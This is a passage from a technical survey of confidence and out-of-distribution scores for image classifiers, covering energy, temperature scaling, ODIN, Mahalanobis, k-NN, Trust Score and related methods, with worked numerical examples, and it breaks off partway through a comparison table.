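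The energy score equals the maximum logit − log MSP, so between two inputs with the same maximum logit, the more ambiguous one has the higher energy score. For example, logits of (10, 10, 0) give an energy score of 10.69 and logits of (10, 0, 0) give 10.00, even though the first prediction is split between two classes with a probability of about 0.5 each.

### Temperature and ODIN

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides every logit by a number T before softmax. It never changes the predicted class or how inputs rank by maximum logit or logit margin, since it divides all these scores by T.

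The effect on MSP is different. Let g_k be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class k. Then

1/MSP − 1 = Σ_{k ≠ top} exp(−g_k/T)

With two classes there is only one gap, and MSP increases with it at any temperature. With three or more classes, T changes how much each gap affects MSP. At a low temperature, the term with the smallest gap dominates the sum, so MSP ranks inputs almost as the logit margin does, as Cattelan and Silva point out. At a high temperature, each term is close to 1 − g_k/T, so MSP ranks inputs by their average gap.

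Image A has gaps of 2 and 10, and image B has two gaps of 5. B's smallest gap is larger than A's, but A has the larger average gap, so which image scores higher depends on T.

| Temperature | MSP of image A | MSP of image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.452 |

The two images swap places in the MSP ranking at a temperature (T) of about 7.7. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which lowering T to 0.3 reorders three images one way and raising it to 3 reorders them another way. Temperature can therefore change the MSP ranking, but the belief that it can't is still common, and Kalita and Singh (2026) repeat it in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

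The effect of this reordering varies between networks. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but barely changed the ranking of errors. Cattelan and Silva instead chose T to optimize selective classification directly, using a normalized AURC where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet, this improved the value from 0.44 to 0.20, while a temperature chosen for calibration reached only 0.35. For VGG16, an older network, tuning T made no difference.

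A network with larger logits behaves like one with a lower temperature. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that a change in logit scale can therefore change the AUROC_f of MSP. A comparison of MSP between two networks partly reflects their logit scales.

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses temperatures as high as 1,000. It also changes the input before scoring it:

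x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x log MSP(x))

ODIN changes each pixel's value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises MSP. This raises log MSP by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the change widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. ODIN needs a backward pass to find the gradient and a second forward pass to score the altered image. Liang et al. tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD test set, which a deployed system would not have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for OOD images when choosing ε.

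### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that MSP can approach 1 on inputs unrelated to the training data. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are Vx + a, where the matrix V and vector a are constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the logit of class k is α(V_k · x) + a_k, so the gap between the class with the largest slope V_k · x and every other class grows linearly with α, and that class's probability tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided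 that no region's V has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

Suppose a classifier has a one-dimensional input x, its training data end at x = 3, and its two logits are 0.5x and 0.2x from there on. MSP is 71% at x = 3, 95% at x = 10 and above 99.99% at x = 50. With a higher temperature, MSP reaches the same values at larger x. Maximum logit and energy also grow without limit in this example. Both scores would fall only in directions where every logit falls.

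The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. But it rules out any general guarantee that MSP falls with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance from x to stored training points. Far from all of those points, a radial basis function network gives every class a probability close to 1/C.

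### Later logit-based scores

Several later scores combine the logits in new ways. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean from the logits, divide the result by its p-norm, (Σ_k |z_k|^p)^(1/p), and take the maximum. The score therefore doesn't depend on the logits' mean or overall scale. The exponent p needs tuning on labeled data, but fewer than 500 images were enough for ImageNet.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others. Unlike the maximum logit, it uses the other classes' logits, and unlike MSP, it weights all gaps equally. Liang, Li and Srikant derived the same formula in 2017 as the high-temperature limit for MSP. Image A scores 6 and image B scores 5, so LogitGap ranks the two images in the same order as energy.

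Liang, Hou and colleagues attribute the weakness of MSP partly to softmax discarding the absolute size of the logits. But LogitGap doesn't depend on their overall level either, since each gap between the largest logit and another equals log(p_max/p_k) and can be computed from the probabilities. Any advantage over MSP must therefore come from how LogitGap weights the gaps. They also prove that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than MSP does when the temperature exceeds 2(C − 1), so the proof doesn't cover the usual temperature of 1. In practice, they average the gaps over only the top N logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs. They choose N using at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers made from those images.

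Kalita and Singh score a prediction by how stable it is under six mild alterations to the image, including rotation, blur and added noise. The score combines the share of predictions that stay the same with the average change in MSP. It was worse than MSP at finding errors on clean images, and for one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the label only if the original logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logit vector. A changed label therefore largely indicates a small margin, which can be computed from the original output alone. The score did add information on noisy images and on images deliberately altered to fool the network.

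*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares an input's whole logit vector with those of its nearest neighbors in a reference set. In one example, a network for handwritten digits labels an image "2". The logit for 2 is fairly ordinary, but the logits for 0 and 8 are unusual for a 2. Unlike the maximum logit and energy, this score compares individual logits with what is normal for the predicted class, but it requires storing reference data and searching them for every new input.

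## How are scores computed from a classifier's latent features?

Most latent-space scores compare an input's features, h, with the features the same network produced for its training data. Some measure only how close the input is to any training data. Others also use the predicted class and competing classes, which makes them more informative about errors.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known latent-space score. An engineer computes it as follows:

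1. Run the N training inputs through the network and record each one's features h_i and label y_i.
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix, shared by all classes: S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).
5. Take the smallest of these distances and negate it, so that the score is −min_c d_c(h).

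The matrix S measures how much training features vary around their class mean in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives deviations less weight in directions where this variation is large.

Suppose h has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the training data consist of four apes, at (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and four bears, at (4, 11), (4, 9), (−4, 11) and (−4, 9). The class means are (0, 0) and (0, 10). Around those means, h₁ has variance 16 and h₂ has variance 1, so the squared distance to the ape mean is h₁²/16 + h₂². The table shows three new inputs, all closer to the ape mean than to the bear mean.

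| Input | Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| C | (12, 0) | 12 | 9 |

B is closer to the ape mean than A in Euclidean distance, but B is three standard deviations away and A is only one, so the Mahalanobis score ranks A higher. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing S with the covariance of the whole dataset. In this example, the whole dataset has a vertical variance of 26, mostly from the gap between apes and bears.

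Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance S. The log density of h under class c is then −½ d_c(h) plus a constant, so the score ranks inputs by their density under the closest class. To justify the assumption, they point to a connection with softmax:

−½ d_c(h) = μ_cᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c − ½ hᵀS⁻¹h

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of h, like a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but so do many other feature distributions, so a softmax classifier does not imply that the features are Gaussian.

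Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the smallest d_c was about as accurate as softmax. This supports the class means, but it doesn't test whether the Gaussian density is right far from them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With many training images, such a test can detect harmless departures from normality, so the rejection alone doesn't mean that the score ranks inputs badly.

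### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the Mahalanobis score often fails on near OOD inputs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the same weakness. Ren and colleagues subtract a second distance, d_0(h), which they compute from the mean and covariance of the whole training set without using the labels:

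relative score = −min_c [d_c(h) − d_0(h)]

Up to a constant, this score is twice the log of the likelihood ratio between the closest class's Gaussian and a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

Ren and colleagues examined why the subtraction helps by splitting d_c into a sum of terms l_j²/λ_j, one per direction, where l_j is the deviation from the class mean in direction j and λ_j is the variance in that direction. They used a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. OOD images were farther from the class means only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions added similar amounts for ID and OOD images, which obscured the difference. Ren and colleagues conjecture that these other directions hold features common to all classes. If so, d_c and d_0 have nearly equal terms there, and the subtraction removes them. Subtracting d_0 raised AUROC_OOD from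 75% to 81%.

For the ape and bear data, the overall mean is (0, 5), so d_0(h) = h₁²/16 + (h₂ − 5)²/26. The horizontal term is the same in d_c and d_0, so it cancels. The relative distance is 8.85 for B and −0.96 for both A and C, even though C lies far to the right of every training example. The relative score therefore works well if the shared directions contain only noise, and badly if OOD inputs differ from the training data mainly in those directions.

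This may be why the relative score did poorly in Anthony and Kamnitsas's medical tests, where the OOD images contained rulers or annotations. Its AUROC_OOD was 7 to 20 points lower than the plain Mahalanobis score's in all four combinations of dataset and network. The subtraction made little difference for some networks that Ren and colleagues pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned. For a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the plain score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%.

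### Distance to the nearest neighbors

The k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) score of Sun and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. They scale every feature vector to unit length, u = h/‖h‖, and measure the Euclidean distance from a new input's u to the u of every training input. The score is the negative of the k-th smallest distance:

k-NN score = −‖u − u_(k)‖

If this distance is r and there are n training inputs, the density of training features around the input is roughly proportional to k/(n r^(D−1)). The exponent is D − 1 because unit-length vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. Ranking inputs by −r therefore ranks them by estimated density.

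With k = 1 and no scaling, the distances in the ape and bear example are 1.0 for A, 4.5 for B and 8.1 for C. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, the k-NN score separates B from C. It also doesn't use the labels, so a neighbor counts the same whether or not it belongs to the predicted class.

### Residual and feature norm

Training features often lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than h. The residual score in *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the negative distance from that subspace:

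residual score = −‖(I − PPᵀ)(h − o)‖

The point o is a new origin chosen to absorb the bias b. Each row of X is one training input's shifted features, h − o. The columns of P are the q leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, which are the directions in which the shifted training features are largest. Wang and colleagues set q to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones, and found that performance changed little over a wide range of q.

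If three-dimensional training features all lie near a plane, for example, the residual is an input's distance from that plane. An input halfway between two classes has a residual of zero if it lies in the plane, so the residual contains no information about which class the input resembles. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for the residual score's uneven results on BiT, an ImageNet network. Its AUROC_OOD was 97.7% on photographs of textures, but only 76.8% on iNaturalist photographs, which often differ from ImageNet classes in fine detail. The average residual was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist. ViM adds the energy score to the residual to restore class information.

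The feature norm is the simplest latent-space score, because it is just the length of h:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_D²)

*Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) interprets the feature norm ‖h‖ as how strongly the input activates the network. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains why the norm might help detect OOD images. A logit can be written as ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k, where θ_k is the angle between h and the weight vector of class k. Cross-entropy training therefore favors long feature vectors for training images, while unfamiliar images may activate the network less. The paper adds that unrecognizable images can still activate the network strongly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, show that the difference in norm between ID and OOD images does not hold for networks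 in general.

### Scores that compare classes

An input can be close to many training examples and still have a high risk of being misclassified. Suppose the training examples near one input include 60 apes and 40 bears. The region is dense, but the label "ape" has about a 40% chance of being wrong. If another input has ten apes and no bears nearby, its region is sparser, but "ape" is probably right. To detect the riskier prediction, a score has to depend on the mix of classes nearby as well as the number of training examples.

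The Mahalanobis score partly reflects a mix of two classes' features, since an input halfway between two well-separated class means is far from both. However, it does not distinguish an input between two classes from one that is far from every class.

#### Trust Score

Trust Score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, makes the comparison directly. It starts by discarding a fraction of each class's training examples, namely those in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers or labeling mistakes. For a new input, it is then a ratio of two distances:

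Trust Score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

Each distance is to the nearest remaining training example of the class. A value below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one, which suggests the prediction may be wrong.

Suppose one input is 2.0 from the nearest ape and 2.2 from the nearest bear, and another is 6 from the nearest ape and 18 from the nearest bear. The classifier labels both "ape". By nearest-neighbor distance, the first input gets the higher confidence, but its Trust Score is 2.2/2.0 = 1.1, compared with 18/6 = 3 for the second. Multiplying all four distances by ten would not change either Trust Score. The ratio takes competing classes into account but discards absolute distances, which are useful for OOD detection.

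Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high Trust Score means that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a low score means that it disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, since even the optimal classifier is wrong 40% of the time in the region with 60 apes and 40 bears. In experiments on five small datasets, Trust Score picked out errors better than the classifier's own confidence. It offered little or no improvement on larger image datasets, and Jiang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

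#### Distance to the decision boundary

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure how far h would have to move before the classifier changed its label. The boundary between the predicted class ŷ and another class c is the flat surface where their logits are equal. Its distance from h is

D_c = (z_ŷ − z_c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖

where w_c is the row of W for class c. The true distance to class c may be longer, because a third class may have the highest logit where h crosses the surface. For the nearest boundary, the formula is exact. Liu and Qin's score, fDBD, averages D_c over all the other classes and divides by the distance from h to the mean μ of all training features:

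fDBD = [1/(C − 1)] Σ_{c≠ŷ} D_c / ‖h − μ‖

Liu and Qin added the division because they found that features far from μ also tend to be far from the boundaries, for both ID and OOD inputs. If the logits at μ are all equal, doubling h − μ doubles every D_c and leaves fDBD unchanged. In that case, fDBD, like Trust Score, does not measure how far the input is from the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier count fDBD as a feature-side score, but its numerators are differences between logits. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, fDBD is proportional to LogitGap divided by ‖h − μ‖. It also shares LogitGap's weakness that a near tie between two classes may hardly lower the average. In a network with 1,000 classes, the closest competing class contributes only one of the 999 terms.

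#### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. For the predicted class, it is

cos(h, μ_ŷ) = h · μ_ŷ / (‖h‖ ‖μ_ŷ‖)

Some scores replace the class mean with the predicted class's weight vector, w_ŷ. The similarity is low if the classifier labels an ape "bear" but the ape's features point away from those of bears in the training set. A variant that uses the closest class mean, regardless of the predicted class, measures only how familiar the features are. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this variant to find unfamiliar features because direct density estimates are unreliable in high dimensions.

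Cosine similarity to one class doesn't account for how similar the input is to the other classes. Some scores therefore apply softmax to the cosine similarities for all classes and take the maximum, as *In or Out?* (2023) describes. With two classes, an input with similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 scores 0.50, while one with similarities of 0.50 and 0.10 scores 0.60. Plain cosine similarity would rank the first input higher.

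*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) removes the part of the feature vector h that lies along the predicted class's weight vector w_ŷ, then takes the cosine between the remainder and the average remainder for training examples of that class. The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's logit, although it can affect the logits of other classes. An OOD input may therefore get a high logit and still have an unusual remainder. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the average.

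### Which layer to read

Recent work mostly computes these scores from the features just before the last layer, but features from earlier layers can be used too. An early layer of an image network produces a grid of activations for each channel. Anthony and Kamnitsas average each grid to get one number per channel and use these numbers as the feature vector.

Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, so they can reveal changes that later layers filter out. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) found that different kinds of OOD images were easiest to detect at different depths. Its method divides the network into several branches and builds a separate detector for each. Anthony and Kamnitsas used early layers to detect rulers and annotations, and reported that the Mahalanobis score was comparatively weak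 at separating correct from wrong predictions whichever layer they used.

Combining layers can raise or lower AUROC_OOD. Lee and colleagues summed Mahalanobis scores from several layers, using weights learned on validation samples. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD set, this raised AUROC_OOD from 93.9% to 98.4%. When Wang and colleagues included lower layers on BiT, AUROC_OOD averaged 56% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the final features alone.

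Combining layers is difficult partly because wider layers produce larger distances. If the features fit the Gaussian model, each channel adds about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the typical value is about 64 for a 64-channel layer and 512 for a 512-channel layer. A simple sum would mostly reflect the wider layer. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a method that divides each layer's distance by its number of channels. The 2023 paper instead subtracts each layer's mean score and divides by its standard deviation.

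### Whether to scale features to unit length

Scaling each feature vector to unit length makes distance depend only on angle, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for unit vectors. Suppose the feature vectors of an ID input and its nearest training example both have length 20 and are 30° apart. An OOD input's vector has length 4, and its nearest training vector has length 5 and is 60° away. The raw distances are 10.4 for the ID input and 4.6 for the OOD input, so the OOD input appears closer to the training data. After scaling, the distances are 0.52 and 1.00, so the ID input is closer.

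Sun and colleagues found that ID features were longer than OOD features in their networks, and that k-NN performed far worse on unscaled features. Müller and Hein found a similar problem with the Mahalanobis score on SwinV2, a vision transformer, where inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-color images often have short feature vectors, so the Mahalanobis score can fail to flag them as OOD even though they look nothing like the training data.

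Müller and Hein therefore scale the features to unit norm before computing the means and the covariance, which helps much more on some networks than on others. Scaling also discards the original norm, which is useful in any network where it separates ID from OOD inputs.

### How many neighbors to use

When k is small, a few odd or mislabeled training examples can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. When k exceeds the number of training examples in a class, the k-th neighbor of a typical input from that class must come from another class. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

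The best k depends on how many training features the engineer stores. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10. This fits the density formula, in which k appears only as a share of n, the number of stored features. Using the average distance to the k nearest neighbors instead of the distance to the k-th neighbor made little difference.

Yang and colleagues describe another problem, called hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few training points can be among the nearest neighbors of a large share of all inputs. An OOD input may then appear close to the training data only because it is near one of these hubs.

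### Estimating a covariance in high dimension

*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives the shortage of training data per class as a reason for sharing one covariance matrix across classes. A covariance matrix for D features has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 131,000 for 512 features and 2.1 million for 2,048. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and 500 points cannot vary in 512 independent directions, so the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse with 512 features. Pooling the deviations from the class means across all 100 classes gives 50,000 points, which is enough.

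Using one covariance matrix for all classes introduces error when the classes' features are spread differently. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's covariance departs from the shared one, on a scale where 0 means the two are identical. The average departure was 0.26 for SwinV2, on which the Mahalanobis score did poorly, and 0.05 for a vision transformer on which it did well.

A covariance estimate can be unreliable even if it is invertible. The distance divides by the variance in each direction, so estimation errors matter most in directions where the variance is small. If the true variance is 0.010 and the estimate is 0.005, that direction counts twice as much as it should. Hundreds of such directions can outweigh the few that separate ID from OOD inputs.

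### What each score requires at deployment

Every score in this section requires the network's internal activations, so none can be computed from an online service that returns only labels or probabilities. All except the feature norm also require something computed from the training data or the weights. The table gives estimates of the storage each score needs for an ImageNet network with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, at four bytes per number.

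| Score | What the engineer stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | nothing | none |
| fDBD | overall mean, distances between weight vectors | 4 MB |
| Cosine to class mean | class means | 8 MB |
| Residual | 1,000 principal directions | 8 MB |
| Mahalanobis | class means, one covariance | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus overall mean and covariance | 42 MB |
| k-NN | all training features | 10.5 GB |
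| Trust Score | all training features and labels | 10.5 GB |

Engineers can shrink the two largest entries. Sun and colleagues' 1% sample takes up about 0.1 GB and had an average AUROC_OOD of 84.6%, compared with 84.4% for the full set. For their larger datasets, Jiang and colleagues skipped the filtering step and reduced the features to 20 dimensions before computing Trust Score.

Liu and Qin timed several scores on a CIFAR-10 network. Classifying an image and computing its MSP took 0.53 milliseconds, and fDBD took no longer. The k-NN score took 1.95 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis score 2.83. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds for MSP, 10.3 for k-NN with all training features and 35.8 for Mahalanobis.

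Mahalanobis distances can be computed faster than this by multiplying h by S^(−1/2) once and then taking Euclidean distances to class means transformed in the same way. For the network in the table, this takes about 6 million multiplications, while an exact k-NN search takes about 2.6 billion. The long times for Mahalanobis probably reflect the researchers' implementations. Retraining the network changes its features, so the stored data for any of these scores must then be recomputed.

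## Why do the two kinds of score order the same inputs differently?

Output-based scores depend on the features h only through the logits, z = Wh + b. Some changes in h leave every logit the same, and others raise the predicted class's logit while moving h away from the training data. Latent-space distances respond to both kinds of change. Misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection also have different ideal scores, so a score that is perfect for one task can fail on the other.

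### Directions that the last layer ignores

If h moves to h + n, where Wn = 0, the logits stay the same because W(h + n) + b = Wh + b, so no output-based score changes. The vectors n with this property form the null space of W. If a network has more features (D) than classes (C), the null space has at least D − C dimensions. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on its outputs. Moving h along one of them usually changes its distance from the training features.

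*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a network cannot distinguish two inputs whose features differ only within the null space. Wang and colleagues describe a demonstration from that paper in which images altered so heavily that they no longer resemble any training class still get high confidence, because the alteration moves their features only within the null space. The paper's score, NuSA, is the share of h's length that lies outside the null space. Wang and colleagues tested NuSA on BiT with texture photographs as the OOD set and got an AUROC_OOD of 95.5%, higher than for any output-based score they tried.

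In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) also consider directions that W maps almost to zero. They order the directions in feature space by how much they affect the logits, then split each ResNet-50 feature vector into a strong-effect part and a weak-effect part of about equal average length. For each part, they compute the cosine similarity to the most similar training features. The table shows the resulting AUROC_OOD in percent.

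| Features used | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effect on the logits | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Weak effect on the logits | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| All | 71.8 | 87.8 |

On far OOD images, a score from the part of the features that hardly affects the prediction was 16 points better than one from the part that determines it. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls features toward the class directions, even for OOD inputs, but leaves the weak-effect directions much as they were in the untrained network. The weak-effect directions would therefore still carry general information about the input. On near OOD images, the weak-effect score was slightly worse than the other, perhaps because these images differ from the training classes mainly in details that the classifier uses. The advantage also depends on the network. Over four OOD sets, the weak-effect score averaged 89.9% on ResNet-50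 but only 76.2% on the smaller MobileNetV2.

Moving h along one particular direction adds the same amount to every logit, which changes energy and the maximum logit but not MSP. Zöngür and colleagues also split the features by how much the training data vary in each direction. The low-variance part had a far-OOD AUROC of 71.6%, which rose to 90.6% when they forced the direction that shifts all logits equally into that part.

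### Directions that raise confidence

Suppose a classifier has two features, u and v, and two equally common classes, cat and dog. The features in each class are Gaussian, with mean (−2, 0) for cats and (2, 0) for dogs, unit variance in each direction and no correlation. The logits are −2u for cat and 2u for dog, so the log-odds of "dog" are 4u and its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−4u)). The last layer gives v zero weight. The table shows what happens when an input moves away from the dog mean.

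| Movement | New position | MSP | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| along v | (2, 4) | 0.9997 | 16 |
| away from the cats | (6, 0) | above 0.9999 | 16 |
| toward the cats | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4 |

Only movement toward the cats lowers both MSP and the Mahalanobis score. Movement along v lowers only the Mahalanobis score, and movement away from the cats lowers the Mahalanobis score but raises MSP.

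The same happens with more classes. Moving h by t·w_k, where w_k is the weight vector of class k, adds t‖w_k‖² to the logit of class k and t(w_j · w_k) to the logit of class j. If the weight vectors differ but have equal lengths, the logit of class k increases the most, so the probability of class k approaches 1 as t grows, whether or not any training features lie in that direction. ReLU networks are highly confident far from the training data for a similar reason.

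### Splitting a logit into length and angle

The logit z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k depends on the lengths of w_k and h, the angle θ_k between them, and a constant b_k. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) reports that the weight norm ‖w_k‖ usually differs little between classes, so differences in the maximum logit come mostly from the feature norm ‖h‖ and the cosine. A long feature vector can therefore produce a high logit even when the cosine is low. With a weight norm of 1 and no bias, a feature vector of length 10 and cosine 0.8 gives a logit of 8, while one of length 20 and cosine 0.45 gives a logit of 9. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that OOD features can be long enough to raise the score.

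Doubling the feature vector h doubles every logit if the biases are zero, so it cannot change the predicted class. The feature norm therefore provides little direct information about whether the label is right, although it may reflect how unfamiliar an input is. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, used the cosine and the norm as separate scores. The table gives their AUROCs in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three training runs.

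| Score | Errors | OOD: TinyImageNet | OOD: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.5 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| Cosine to the predicted class's weights | 84.1 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Feature norm | 52.2 | 52.0 | 71.7 |
| Predicted class's logit, without bias | 79.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 |

The norm detected errors at close to chance level and house numbers somewhat better than chance. Multiplying the cosine by the norm raised AUROC by about five points on house numbers and lowered it by three and a half on errors. Multiplying by the weight norm as well gives the logit without its bias, which raised AUROC by almost four more points on house numbers and lowered it by about one more on errors. MSP's AUROC was seven points higher than this logit's on errors and eight points lower on house numbers. The norm's AUROC on house numbers varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

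Zhang and Xiang ran a similar comparison on another CIFAR-100 network, averaging over six OOD sets. The cosine had an AUROC_OOD of 81.8%, the norm 56.9%, the maximum logit 81.0% and MSP 76.2%. For a network trained with a different loss, the norm's AUROC was 43.9%, so OOD features tended to be longer than ID features.

Zhang and Xiang attribute the gap between MSP and the maximum logit mainly to softmax, which they say removes much of the norm. Some of the norm's influence remains, because doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature, which raises MSP.

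### The ideal score for each task

The same short argument gives the ideal score for both tasks. Let f be the density of inputs in the group that should score high, and g the density in the group that should score low. Take two inputs, x and x′. If we draw one input from each group, the chance of getting x from the high group and x′ from the low group is proportional to f(x)g(x′). The chance of the opposite arrangement is proportional to f(x′)g(x). Ranking x above x′ is therefore the better choice when

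f(x)g(x′) > f(x′)g(x), or equivalently f(x)/g(x) > f(x′)/g(x′)

A score equal to f/g orders every pair of inputs the better way, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, to obtain a stronger result for OOD detection. The lemma implies that f/g also gives the highest possible true positive rate at every false positive rate.

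For OOD detection, f is the ID density and g is the OOD density, so the ideal score is

p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x)

For misclassification detection, let r(x) be the true probability that the predicted class is right, and let a be the classifier's accuracy. Correctly classified inputs have density p_ID(x) r(x)/a, and misclassified inputs have density p_ID(x)(1 − r(x))/(1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives

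[(1 − a)/a] × r(x)/(1 − r(x))

This increases with r(x), so r(x) is an ideal score. Suppose two predictions have a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the 90% prediction is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

The density p_ID(x) cancels out, so the ideal score for errors does not depend on how common an input is. The ideal score for OOD detection does not depend on the labels. If more of the inputs in one region of feature space were dogs instead of cats, r would change there but p_ID/p_OOD would not. If photographs of an easily recognized breed became more common, p_ID would rise for them but r would stay the same. Knowing one ideal score for every input therefore does not determine the other.

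Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know every relevant quantity. The labels are noisiest at one end of the range, and the training data are sparse elsewhere. When each ideal score rejected 20% of the inputs, the one for prediction error rejected the noisy region and the one for OOD detection rejected the sparse regions. Of the inputs rejected by at least one score, at most 1% were rejected by both.

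MSP equals r(x) if the softmax probabilities are accurate. The Mahalanobis score is harder to justify as the ideal score for OOD detection, because it estimates only the ID density and has no term for p_OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking by ID density is equivalent to distinguishing ID inputs from uniform noise. They see this as one reason density estimates often fail on images, since a model learns little about photographs of other classes by separating photographs from noise. The same reasoning applies in feature space, where the ideal ranking changes with the OOD set even if the classifier stays the same. Li and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that output-based and latent-space scores both measure the wrong thing.

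### Seven inputs ranked both ways

The cat and dog classifier shows how much the two rankings can differ. Suppose it labels seven inputs "dog". Three are dogs, two are cats whose features lie just on the dog side of the boundary, and two are OOD images of airplanes. Rank 1 means the highest confidence.

| Input (u, v) | Group | Log-odds, 4u | MSP | MSP rank | Squared distance | Mahalanobis rank |
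|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | correct | 8 | 0.9997 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
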